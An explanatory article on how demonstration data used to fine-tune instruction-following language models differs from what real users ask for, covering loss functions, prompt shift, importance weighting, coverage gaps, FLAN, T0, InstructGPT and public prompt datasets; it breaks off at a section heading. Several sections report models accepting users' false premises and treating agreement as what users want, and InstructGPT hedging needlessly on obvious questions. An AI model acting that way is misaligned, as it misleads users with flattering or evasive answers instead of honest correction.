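# Gaps between annotators' demonstrations and users' needs in training instruction-following models

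## How demonstrations train a model, and where they fall short of real use

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Developers first train it only to predict the text in a huge body of writing. The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge, but it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. For example, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) notes that a base model may follow "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", since a list of quiz questions is a plausible document.

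To turn a base model into an assistant, developers train it on demonstrations, each of which pairs a prompt (the text that a user or annotator gives the model) with an answer for the model to imitate. This is called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. In early systems, annotators hired or recruited by the developer wrote most of the answers and many of the prompts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts for SFT of OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Developers usually follow SFT with preference training, in which the model learns from annotators' or other models' judgements of which of several answers is better.

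A small number of examples can have a large effect because the base model already has most of what it needs. Lambert compares how two models respond to "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base gives the right name, then adds unrelated facts about executive orders and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through SFT and the later stages, names George W. Bush, adds his dates in office and stops. Both models had the fact, and the additional training changed the form of the answer.

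Most of the people who write demonstrations are not the people who will use the model. They ask for different things, in different proportions, and when they answer someone else's prompt they have to guess what that person wanted. Using a model to write the data does not remove this mismatch. According to Lambert's book, sets of about 10,000 human-written examples gave the best results soon after the release of ChatGPT. By the book's September 2026 edition, large sets of model-written data worked best on most tasks, and about a million prompts were enough for an excellent starting point. The advice that the best prompts resemble the tasks the model will eventually face did not change. A model that writes prompts tends to produce certain kinds, so someone still has to check that they resemble those tasks.

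### What the training loss rewards

Suppose there are $N$ demonstrations, with prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and answers $y_1, \dots, y_N$. SFT adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability the model assigns to the annotator's whole answer, given the prompt. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) writes the same loss as a sum instead of an average, which doesn't change which model minimizes it. A model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of the answer is the product of the token probabilities, and its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. This is the same loss as in the first training stage, except that developers usually leave out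 the prompt's tokens, so the model is trained to predict only the answer.

Because of the logarithm, the penalty is much larger when the model gives a demonstrated answer a low probability. The penalty is about 0.1 at a probability of 0.9, about 0.7 at 0.5, and 4.6 at 0.01, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

The loss rewards the model for giving high probability to what the annotator wrote, so truth and usefulness affect training only through the annotator's choice of words. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) describe some consequences in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. The loss doesn't distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as the wrong choice among synonyms. It also pushes the model to spread probability over all the demonstrations, including bad ones, because giving any of them very low probability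 raises the loss sharply. A subtler problem is that the model always continues the annotator's text in training, but in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes.

These complaints mattered somewhat in practice. Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and asked people to compare the results with summaries written by the original posters. Judges preferred the model's summary 61% of the time for a 1.3-billion-parameter model with preference training, and 43% of the time for a model about ten times larger that had only imitated the human summaries. Preference training also led to longer summaries, which accounted for about a third of its advantage in a comparison at 6.7 billion parameters.

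### Three gaps between demonstrations and use

The training distribution is how often each kind of prompt occurs in the training data, and the use distribution is how often each kind occurs in real use. Prompt shift is a difference between the two. Answer mismatch is a difference between the answer an annotator writes for a prompt and the answer the user needed for the same prompt. A coverage gap is a kind of request that users make but that has few or no demonstrations.

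Suppose the staff of a small firm use an assistant trained on annotators' demonstrations. There is prompt shift if the annotators mostly asked for poems and the staff mostly ask for spreadsheet formulas. There is answer mismatch if an employee types "summarise this contract" and wants the termination dates, but annotators answered such prompts with a smooth paragraph about the parties and the purpose. There is a coverage gap if someone pastes in half a delivery schedule in Welsh and wants the clashes marked, but no annotator wrote anything of the kind. A coverage gap deserves its own name because the usual remedy for prompt shift fails there, although it could also be treated as extreme prompt shift, with a training frequency at or near zero.

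Recent theory also uses "coverage" in a second sense. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to describe how much probability a model gives to good answers. This matters because later training, or picking the best of many samples, can only bring out answers that the model already produces occasionally. A coverage gap, by contrast, is a property of a set of prompts, and a model may well give decent probability to a good answer for a request that no demonstration resembles.

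### Prompt shift, and correcting it with weights

Prompt shift can make a model look better than it is. For example, a model might succeed on 95% of the requests that are common among the annotators' prompts and 50% of those that are rare among them.

| Kind of request | Share of annotators' prompts | Share of users' prompts | Success rate | Use share ÷ training share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 98% | 80% | 95% | 0.82 |
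| Rare | 2% | 20% | 50% | 10 |

The model succeeds on 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 50% = 94.1% of prompts in the annotators' mix and 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 50% = 86% of prompts in the users' mix. The failure rate more than doubles, from 5.9% to 14%, and a test on prompts from the same annotators would not have shown this.

Statisticians have studied this situation for decades under the name covariate shift. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) defines it as inputs occurring with different frequencies in training and in use, while the distribution of answers for any given input stays the same. The second condition is a strong assumption here because it rules out answer mismatch.

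The standard correction is importance weighting. Write $p(x)$ for the frequency of a prompt in training, $u(x)$ for its frequency in use, and $\ell(x)$ for the model's average loss on that prompt. Give each prompt the weight $w(x) = u(x)/p(x)$. Then

$$\sum_x p(x)\,w(x)\,\ell(x) = \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{u(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(x) = \sum_x u(x)\,\ell(x).$$

The training frequencies cancel, so the weighted average over the annotators' prompts becomes an average over the users' prompts. The last column of the table gives the weights for the example. Applying them to a test corrects the misleading 94.1% to 86%. A developer can also apply them to the training loss, so that each rare demonstration counts ten times as much as it would unweighted and each common one about four fifths as much.

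In principle, the training loss might not need weighting. If the right answers do not depend on the mix of prompts, a sufficiently flexible model with unlimited data would learn them all from either the annotators' mix or the users'. Kimura and Hino note that the classical case for weighting concerns simpler models, which must trade accuracy on some inputs against accuracy on others, though later work found a need for it in more flexible models too. Real datasets are limited, so the shortage of examples matters even for a flexible model. Of 13,000 demonstrations in the annotators' proportions, only 260 would deal with the rare requests.

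Weighting gives those 260 examples more influence, including any noise in them, but adds no new ones. By a standard formula for effective sample size, the weighted set of 13,000 gives about as precise an average as 4,900 prompts drawn directly from use. If some kind of request makes up 1% of use but has a single demonstration, that demonstration gets a weight of 130, so everything the annotator happened to do in it, including typos and odd formatting, counts 130 times. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) warns that a predictor can depend on a few training points or even one. A common compromise is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, the rare requests in the example would make up about 6.7% of the training loss, between the annotators' 2% and the users' 20%. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*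 (2026), the best power depends on things the developer does not know in advance, including how severe the shift is and how noisy the data are.

To calculate the weights, a developer also has to know how often each kind of prompt occurs in use. There may be no record of this for a model that has not been released. Even with a record, someone has to sort the free-text prompts into kinds before counting them. Developers most need the weights when the two distributions are far apart, but Kimura and Hino report that estimates of the ratio between them become much less accurate in that case.

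### Where the training frequency is zero

If the annotators wrote none of the rare requests, the weight for these requests would be 20% divided by zero, and there would be no demonstrations to apply it to. The weighted loss would then cover only the 80% of use that the annotators did think of. It would be the same however well or badly the model answered the other 20%.

Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, proved in general that the weighted loss equals the true loss in use when the training data cover everything that occurs in use. They also proved that when some part of use lies outside the training data, the weighted loss is too small for every possible model, because that part is missing from the sum. This holds if the loss is always positive, as the usual training losses are. A developer who minimises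 the weighted loss is then no longer minimising an approximation to the loss that users would experience.

The model's behaviour in the missing part then depends on how it extends what it has learned. Fang and colleagues show this with a toy problem. A model must separate red points from blue ones in a grid of four squares, but its training data covers only the two squares on the left. The weighted method does well on all four squares in one layout of the colours but fails completely in another. Their own method adds examples from the missing squares to the training data, here one point per square, and works in both layouts.

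The same holds for language models, though chance plays a much larger part, and a model may still get a request right without a demonstration of it. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) finds that how well SFT carries over to new problems depends critically on the scale of the data, especially on whether they include rarely used solution methods. But no choice of weights can supply a missing example, so someone has to find out what users ask for.

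### Why more of the same answers cannot cure answer mismatch

Answer mismatch would remain even if the two sets of prompts matched perfectly. The basic reason, which Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged, is that their annotators had not written the users' prompts and could misread what the users meant. Sometimes the text of a prompt doesn't show which meaning the user intended. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks about phones and means land lines, while the model answers about mobile phones. An annotator who saw only the prompt could easily write the same wrong answer.

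It is tempting to think that this averages out with enough annotators. It does not, and the loss shows why. Fix one prompt $x$ and let $a(y \mid x)$ be the proportion of annotators who would write answer $y$. With a great many demonstrations, the average loss on this prompt approaches

$$-\sum_y a(y \mid x)\log p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

which is smallest when $p_\theta(y \mid x) = a(y \mid x)$, that is, when the model gives each answer exactly as often as annotators do. The answers that users need appear nowhere in the expression. Chen and colleagues describe the same limit: as data and model size grow, one expects the distance between the model and the distribution behind the data to shrink towards zero.

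Suppose the prompt is "explain this error message". Seven in ten annotators write a short tutorial and three give a one-line fix, but nine in ten users want the one-line fix and the rest want the tutorial. A perfectly trained model that samples its answers will write the tutorial 70% of the time. Because the prompt doesn't show which answer a user wants, the model gives users what they want in 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34% of cases. More demonstrations from the same annotators would not fix this, because they would only make the estimate of the annotators' 70% more precise, to within roughly five percentage points with a hundred demonstrations and half a point with ten thousand.

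Weighting prompts does not help either, because multiplying the loss on a prompt by ten does not change which solution minimizes it. Fang and colleagues, who call this kind of change "class-posterior shift", instead weight pairs of input and answer. In the example, that would mean counting the one-line fixes more heavily than the tutorials. This could work, but to set the weights, a developer needs a sample of what users want, which more work from the same annotators does not provide. If no annotator wrote the answer that users need, there is no example to weight more heavily, and calculating the weight again requires dividing by zero.

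### How much of real use a sample misses

Coverage gaps can occur even when annotators are careful. Suppose a developer's 13,000 prompts are a random sample of real use, and every answer is exactly what the user needed. The only prompt shift then comes from chance in sampling, and there is no answer mismatch. A type of request with frequency $f$ is still absent from $n$ random draws with probability $(1-f)^n$. With 13,000 draws, that probability is about 27% for a type that makes up 1 in 10,000 prompts and about 88% for one that makes up 1 in 100,000.

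Rare types of prompt can together make up a large share of use, even though each one hardly matters alone. If types that each account for 1 in 100,000 prompts make up 20% of use, there are 20,000 of them, and the sample will miss roughly 17,560, or 88%. The missed types then account for 88% of that 20%, or about 17.6% of everything users ask. Collecting ten times as many prompts would reduce that share to about 5.5%, but would cost ten times as much.

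The 17.6% is the missing mass, the probability that the next draw will be of a type that did not occur in the sample. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the problem of estimating it to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on it at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. Their method, the Good–Turing estimate, uses only the sample, even though the sample contains none of the missing types. As Kalai and Vempala state it in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), the estimate is the number of items that appear exactly once divided by the number of draws.

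This works because a prompt whose type occurs only once in the sample would have been new to someone who had seen only the other prompts. The share of such prompts in the sample therefore estimates how often a fresh draw brings a new type. In the example, about 2,280 of the 20,000 rare types should occur exactly once. Dividing by 13,000 gives the expected 17.6%, provided the other 80% of use consists of types common enough to occur repeatedly.

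The estimate is fairly precise. For 13,000 draws, the error bound in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* is about 4.5 percentage points in either direction at 95% confidence, regardless of the number of types or their frequencies. But more data may not solve the problem. Kalai and Vempala note that in some distributions with long tails of rare items, a constant fraction of the items appears only once even as the dataset grows.

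The estimate depends on what counts as a type. If every distinct wording is its own type, nearly every prompt occurs once and the estimate approaches 100%. If the types are ten broad headings such as "rewriting" and "brainstorming", it will be close to zero. Neither figure is wrong, but the estimate would reveal much about the model's likely failures only if the types grouped prompts the model handles similarly and separated those it handles differently. There is no agreed way to do this.

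The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass assumes that prompts are drawn independently from real use, so it fails when annotators invent them. The number of types that occur once then indicates how often an annotator's next prompt would be of a new type, rather than how often a user's would. Suppose a developer gives annotators a list of 50 types of task and collects 260 prompts for each, 13,000 in all. No type occurs just once, so the estimate is zero, even if a fifth of what users want is not on the list. Annotators who are told to be original and try never to repeat themselves produce many types that occur once, which makes the estimate high whether or not users would ever ask for such things. Their prompts are also not independent, since each one depends on what the annotator has already written.

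Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) met the same limit in another setting. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, they used a related technique to estimate how many useful prompt fragments their search had not yet found. They caution that the estimate covers only fragments their own sampling process had yet to draw, so it excludes any that none of their sources would ever produce.

A developer with a random sample of real prompts can measure the gap directly instead of estimating it, by counting the prompts whose type has no demonstration. For the developer with the list of 50 tasks, a few hundred real prompts would be enough to show that the list misses a fifth of what users ask for.

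## 2021–2022: from academic tasks to prompts sent by customers

In 2021, two research groups built demonstrations from existing datasets. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with text, had long tested their systems on narrow tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or answering a question about a paragraph. Each item in a dataset for these tasks comes with a correct answer, so phrasing the item as a request turns it into a demonstration.

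### Academic datasets rewritten as instructions

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google (2021) converted 62 public datasets into instructions. They wrote ten templates for each dataset, each wording the instruction differently. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for instance by asking for a film review instead of asking whether a given review was positive. The researchers then fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter base model on the combined data and called the result FLAN.

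"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" tested whether FLAN had learned to follow instructions in general by sorting the datasets into 12 clusters by type of task and holding out whole clusters. A model tested on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) was trained without any inference datasets, and without the paraphrasing datasets, because those were so similar. Holding out one dataset at a time would have been easier, but a model could then have learned the task from similar datasets. Holding out whole clusters required training a separate model for each one.

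Given an instruction but no worked examples, FLAN outscored GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter base model, on 20 of 25 datasets. Scores on held-out clusters rose as Wei and colleagues added clusters to the training data, and had not levelled off at seven. They were substantially lower when the training data had only inputs and outputs, without instructions. But fine-tuning worsened performance on held-out tasks for models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. Fine-tuning also improved scores on only three of seven tasks that mostly amount to finishing a sentence, where an instruction adds little.

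Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, trained a similar model called T0. They also used 62 datasets in 12 tasks, but held out four tasks at once from a single model. Thirty-six contributors wrote the templates, and the organisers encouraged them to be creative. One template for spotting duplicate questions is written from the viewpoint of a Quora administrator who wants to know whether to merge two posts. T0 had 11 billion parameters and matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets. Going from one template per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on 8 of the 11. A 3-billion-parameter version also improved on held-out tasks, unlike the small FLAN models. Sanh and colleagues thought their more varied prompts or different kind of base model might explain this.

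These held-out tasks were all still academic, and the choice of datasets left several gaps in coverage. Sanh and colleagues left out datasets in other languages, programming languages, and anything that needed specialised knowledge, such as biomedicine. Templates had to be grammatical, and the organisers removed those that required explicit counting. They measured accuracy on every evaluation dataset they reported. For questions with fixed options, they compared the probabilities the model gave each option, so T0 could score well without writing a paragraph. The training also carried over only partly to other academic tasks. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) found that Llama 2 models trained on FLAN data scored higher on tasks like those in training than on others.

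### How OpenAI got its first instructions

OpenAI's customers paid for access to GPT-3 through an API, which let their software use the model. They could also type prompts into a web page called the Playground. Because GPT-3 was a base model, many customers had learned to give it the beginning of a document to continue, such as "The name of the next Star Wars movie is". They did not often send instructions, so Ouyang and colleagues had to ask annotators to write the first ones.

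OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. These annotators wrote three kinds of prompt. For plain prompts, they made up any task they liked, as long as the collection stayed varied. For few-shot prompts, they wrote an instruction and several worked examples, such as "Give the sentiment for a tweet" followed by tweets marked positive or negative. For user-based prompts, they started from the uses people had described when applying to join the API's waitlist.

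The user-based prompts were an early attempt to make the training data more like real use. But to protect applicants' privacy, a separate annotator first turned the applications into vague, high-level tasks. The prompt writers therefore had to invent the details, which often make real requests difficult.

The few-shot prompts make the dataset look more varied than it was. The team turned each instruction with $K$ worked examples into $K$ demonstrations, each asking for one of the answers and showing the other $K-1$ examples as context. An instruction with ten examples therefore counts as ten prompts. A calculation that assumes 13,000 independent prompts underestimates how much of real use this dataset would miss, because it contained fewer distinct instructions.

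In early 2021, OpenAI released a beta version of the first model trained on these demonstrations to its customers. Customers now had a reason to type instructions, and OpenAI collected their prompts from the Playground to train later versions. The share of customer prompts differed greatly across three training stages.

| Training stage | Prompts written by annotators | Prompts sent by customers | Customers' share |
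|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | 11% |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 80% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 100% |

A reward model learns from annotators' rankings to predict which of several answers they would prefer. In reinforcement learning, the language model generates answers to prompts and the reward model scores them, so customers' prompts can be used at this stage without anyone writing or ranking answers to each one. In the SFT stage, where annotators had to write an answer to every prompt, they also wrote nearly nine in ten of the prompts.

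The two sources also differed in length. In the SFT data, the median prompt was 324 tokens long for annotators and 67 for customers, while the median demonstrated answer was 18 tokens long for annotators' prompts and 39 for customers'. The few-shot prompts probably explain much of this, because worked examples make a prompt long and an answer such as "Positive" is short. The model learned mainly from long prompts with very short answers, but the customer prompts in the final test had a median length of 49 tokens.

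### Customers' prompts as a sample of use

The customers' prompts were also an imperfect sample of use. The team removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and kept at most 200 from each user. Without these rules, a few heavy users could have dominated the data, but the rules also made repetitive requests rarer in training than in use. The team took prompts only from the Playground, where it was easier to get consent, not from the products that customers had built on the API. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the customers leaned towards OpenAI's own networks, because for most of the project they came from a waitlist that had started with the company's employees.

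An automatic language classifier classified over 96% of the dataset as English, but the team thought the true share might be 99% or more because the classifier made mistakes. The remainder included prompts in at least 20 other languages.

They split the data by user ID, so nobody with prompts in the training set had any in the test set. One person often sends many versions of the same request. Someone building a tool for product descriptions, for example, might try thirty wordings in an afternoon. A random split would put some of those in training and others in the test, which would inflate the model's score. The test set had 3,196 prompts, an average of 1.81 per customer, so it covered about 1,770 customers.

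Splitting the training and test data by user shows whether the training carries over from some Playground customers to others, but not how well the model would work for people who never got past the waitlist or for the public using a customer's finished product. This limit soon mattered more because OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default on its API in January 2022 (*Aligning language models to follow instructions*, 2022).

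### What customers asked for

Contractors sorted the customers' prompts in the reward model's dataset into ten uses.

| Use | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Generation (writing new text) | 45.6% |
| Open question answering | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarisation | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Other | 3.5% |
| Closed question answering (from a given text) | 2.6% |
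| Extraction | 1.9% |

Classification and question answering, the staples of academic datasets, made up only about 18% of customers' use, while generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. Ouyang and colleagues attributed the mismatch partly to academic datasets favouring tasks that a program can score, which is far easier for a label than for a story. They also thought it was hard for such datasets to include a wide enough variety of the inputs that real users care about.

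The customers' prompts were also messier. The paper's examples, which are invented but modelled on real usage, include misspellings, half-finished texts and the fragment "start with where". Wider comparisons of what people ask for became possible only with the public chat logs of later years.

To measure the effect of the mismatch, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the FLAN data, and separately on the data of T0++, a T0 variant with extra datasets. They cut the T0++ data from 96 million examples to about one million to make it comparable to FLAN's. Using prompts from customers, annotators then compared each model's answers with those of the SFT baseline, GPT-3 fine-tuned only on the OpenAI demonstrations. The T0 model won 26.8% of comparisons, the FLAN model 29.8%, and InstructGPT, which had also been trained on annotators' preferences, 73.4%.

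Ouyang and colleagues describe the FLAN and T0 models as slightly worse than the SFT baseline. This seems to understate the gap, since the models lost about seven comparisons in ten, though a small but consistent difference in quality could produce that result. Good results on held-out academic tasks had not predicted good results on customers' prompts. The FLAN recipe had beaten GPT-3 on most of the datasets Google tried, but the judges rated the FLAN-trained GPT-3 about the same as an ordinary GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt.

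Conversely, a model tuned for customers' requests became worse at the kind of task that academic datasets contain. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, GPT-3 scored 64.3 without worked examples, on a scale of 0 to 100 that measures overlap with the correct answers. After preference training, the score fell to 43.7. Mixing some of the original pretraining text into the later training recovered most of the loss, bringing the score to 59.9.

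### How far the comparison isolates the data

The gap between InstructGPT's 73.4% and the FLAN model's 29.8% reflects two differences, because InstructGPT was trained on different data and also used a reward model and reinforcement learning. The SFT baseline is a better comparison for judging the effect of the data. It started from the same base model as the FLAN and T0 models and also learned by imitation, so the demonstrations account for more of the difference between it and them.

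InstructGPT's improvement over the SFT baseline doesn't isolate the benefit of preference training. The SFT set had only 1,430 customer prompts, while the later stages added tens of thousands, so some of the improvement may have come from training on more realistic requests.

The SFT baseline did better than the academic models with far less training data, so the amount of data cannot explain its advantage. The versions of FLAN and T0 that the team chose were each trained on 896,000 examples. The SFT baseline went through 12,725 demonstrations 16 times, or about 204,000 examples counting repeats.

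The comparison is confounded, however, because the academic and OpenAI data differed in their answers as well as their prompts. Many academic answers are a single label or a short phrase, so the FLAN model might have lost partly because it answered too briefly, even when it interpreted a customer's request correctly. Changing the prompts alone would not have fixed that. The result also does not show how much the customers' prompts contributed, since the SFT set mixed them with many more prompts from annotators. Measuring their contribution would require training separate models on equal numbers of prompts from each source, with answers written by the same people.

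The judges came from the group that had written the demonstrations. They had gone through the same introduction to the project and asked the researchers about difficult cases in the same chat room. They may well have preferred answers written the way they had learned to write them, and the SFT baseline imitated those answers. When labelling the training data, annotators put helpfulness to the user first, but the team had them put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. This change may have reduced any advantage the baseline had with these judges.

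The test prompts may also have favoured the baseline. Customers had written them for earlier InstructGPT models, which had learned from some of the same demonstrations. People tend to stop asking a model for things that never work. Ouyang and colleagues recognised that this was unfair to GPT-3, so they also tested their models on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results changed little.

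These problems make the size of the gap hard to interpret. They probably don't account for all of it, since the SFT baseline had much less data and the two mixes of tasks were so different. But the 29.8% and 26.8% figures measure the combined effect of the prompts, answers and judges, not the effect of prompt shift alone.

### Annotators who wrote none of the training data

Ouyang and colleagues checked in two ways whether their models had learned only the preferences of the 40 original annotators. For one check, they hired a separate group of annotators who produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original annotators.

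"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" also divided its original annotators into five groups and trained reward models on the rankings of four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted which answer an annotator would prefer 72.4% of the time for annotators in the training groups and 69.6% for those in the group left out. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so about an eighth of the advantage over guessing disappeared with new annotators. Accuracy could not have been much higher in any case, since the annotators agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

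These results are encouraging, but they show only a narrow kind of generalisation. The separate annotators came from the same two vendors as the original ones. The five groups in the reward-model test were even more alike, because their members had all passed the same screening, which selected partly for agreement with the researchers' judgements. In a voluntary survey that 19 annotators answered, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. People with other backgrounds might rank the answers differently, and neither check would detect this.

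### Guessing what a customer meant

A more basic limit is that none of these judges had sent the prompts. As Ouyang and colleagues admitted, the judges had to guess the intent of customers they had never met, and they could not see where an answer would appear. A request for a short description might have come from a shop, a school or a novelist, and the best answer could differ for each.

Held-out annotators do not solve this problem, because they are also guessing what the customer wanted. If most people misread a prompt in the same way, the original annotators will demonstrate the wrong answer, the new ones will approve of it, and the agreement rate will be high. Only the customer could say that the answer was useless, and the evaluation did not include customers' judgments.

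The rules for skipping prompts probably hid some of the worst gaps between demonstrations and users' needs. Annotators skipped prompts whose task was very unclear, and in evaluations they generally skipped those that needed expertise they lacked. Both rules are sensible, since a guess makes a poor demonstration, but they removed requests that an outsider was most likely to misjudge. The second rule removed such requests from the test itself. Annotators still marked the intent as unclear for 7.9% of the test prompts.

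The researchers' own instructions could also create answer mismatch. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT produced an answer that nobody could accurately predict the result, followed by a list of the factors involved, although the pumpkin would obviously be destroyed. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that such hedging arose partly because they had told annotators to reward modesty about what one knows, and the reward model had learned to favor hedging from the annotators' ratings.

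### Rare requests that worked

French and code made up a tiny part of the training data, yet InstructGPT could often handle both. One example prompt was a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 continued with more story prompts in French, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Another prompt contained a short program and a question about the purpose of one of its lists. GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT explained the list's purpose, though not quite correctly.

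This is evidence that a model can learn something like "do what the prompt asks" from English demonstrations and apply it elsewhere. The base model had already learned much French and code in pretraining, so it may have needed to learn only to answer requests. However, the evidence is thin. Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompts to illustrate the point, though they did not select among the outputs, and they did not count successes and failures. They noticed that InstructGPT often replied in English to requests in other languages. GPT-3 also answered the code question properly about half the time.

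*Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (2022) provided a more systematic test soon afterwards, using models pretrained on text in many languages. Fine-tuning them on English tasks with English prompts improved their performance on tasks in languages that had appeared only in pretraining. Adding tasks in other languages to the fine-tuning data improved results further, including in English. Transfer between languages therefore helped, but it did not fully replace demonstrations.

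### False premises

InstructGPT handled questions with false premises badly. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it generated an answer stating that there was no clear reason but many theories, and that, according to some experts, eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the training set had few prompts with false premises and that the models did not generalise well to them. They expected that deliberately collecting prompts on which the model failed would greatly reduce the problem.

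The researchers' instructions for the final evaluations said that if a prompt asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should reject the premise. But few training prompts contained false premises, so the model had little chance to learn to reject them.

There is good evidence that questions with false presuppositions are common in real life and rare in curated data. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) studied about 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Annotators used the most popular reply to each question to decide whether the question assumed something untrue, and found that 25% did. For example, one person asked how power plants store current, which they do not. By the same definition, under 5% of the questions in Natural Questions, one of the datasets in FLAN's question-answering cluster, had a false presupposition, probably because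 its creators had filtered the questions aggressively. The Reddit forum may well attract more misconceptions than OpenAI's customers had, so the 25% figure cannot be applied directly to the API.

Rarity alone does not fully explain the failures, because French was rare too. One difference is that the usual behaviour of doing what the prompt asks gives the right result for a French story but the wrong one for a question about eating socks. A gap in the demonstrations may do little harm where behaviour learned from other demonstrations fits the request, and much more where the user needs the opposite. All of the examples are consistent with this explanation, but they are too few to establish it.

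InstructGPT also failed at some kinds of instructions that were common in its training data. About a quarter of the SFT prompts contained an explicit constraint, yet performance dropped when a prompt combined several, as in a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. It also dropped when a single constraint was difficult for language models, such as writing a summary in a given number of sentences. Particular combinations of constraints may have been rare in the data, but more demonstrations would not necessarily have taught the model to count sentences.

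OpenAI (2022) gave a different account of false premises when it released ChatGPT, a model closely related to InstructGPT, in November 2022. It said the dialogue format made it possible for the model to challenge incorrect premises. Its demonstration used the prompt "Tell me about when Christopher Columbus came to the US in 2015" (quoted in MIT Technology Review, 2022). In the sample OpenAI published, InstructGPT replied that Columbus had come in 2015 and was very excited to be there. Comparing the two models can't show whether the format made the difference, because ChatGPT also had new training data.

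Later models still often fail to challenge false claims in users' queries. In December 2025, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026). They worked each of about 13,000 claims into five queries, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article supporting the claim. The models failed to challenge 26–42% of false claims across all five types of query, and 37–70% when the query demanded an article. Such a demand makes the model choose between doing what the user asked and correcting the user, and Sathyanathan and colleagues think models may treat agreement as what the user wants. A language model wrote most of the queries, so the rates may differ for questions that people write themselves.

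Models of similar size can also differ widely in how often they accept false premises. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small model that runs on users' own devices and found that it confidently answered 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises. Comparable Gemma and Llama models did so for about 26% and 13%. Small models can therefore reject most false premises, which suggests that the difference comes more from training than from size, though the comparison doesn't show whether the better models were trained on more questions of this kind.

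## 2023–2026: comparing prompts from annotators, users and models

OpenAI did not release its customers' prompts, so outsiders could not compare them with what annotators write. From 2023, several public datasets made such comparisons possible. Their prompts came from company staff, volunteers, users and models, and each collection method favours some kinds of request over others.

### Who wrote the prompts

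Staff at the software company Databricks wrote Dolly, a set of 15,011 prompts with answers. People who write prompts for their employer probably choose presentable requests that make sense without background and that they know how to answer. About 13,500 volunteers contributed 46,283 conversations to Open Assistant. They could follow their own interests, but they were people willing to work on an open chatbot for free, which shaped what those interests were, and most had no practical need for an answer.

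Self-Instruct is a method for getting a model to write prompts. Researchers show the model a few example tasks, ask for more in the same format, and discard any too similar to those they already have. Alpaca is the best-known dataset made this way. *From REAL to SYNTHETIC* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Alpaca's creators used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to turn 175 seed tasks into 52,000 prompts, or about 300 per seed. The method favours requests to which the model assigns high probability given the seed tasks. The model also has no problems of its own to ask about, such as a broken spreadsheet or a half-written letter.

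ShareGPT contains real ChatGPT conversations that people uploaded through a browser extension. It therefore favours conversations they thought were worth sharing.

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) avoided that problem by recording every conversation. The researchers put two free chatbots online, one running GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4. Anyone who agreed to the release of their transcripts could use them without an account. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the researchers collected just over a million conversations from about 205,000 internet addresses. The chatbots appealed most to people who could not easily get the same models elsewhere. About 30% of the addresses were in Russia, mainland China or Hong Kong, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT. Many users probably had a technical background, because the chatbots were hosted on Hugging Face, a site for machine-learning developers.

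### Tasks that academic datasets leave out

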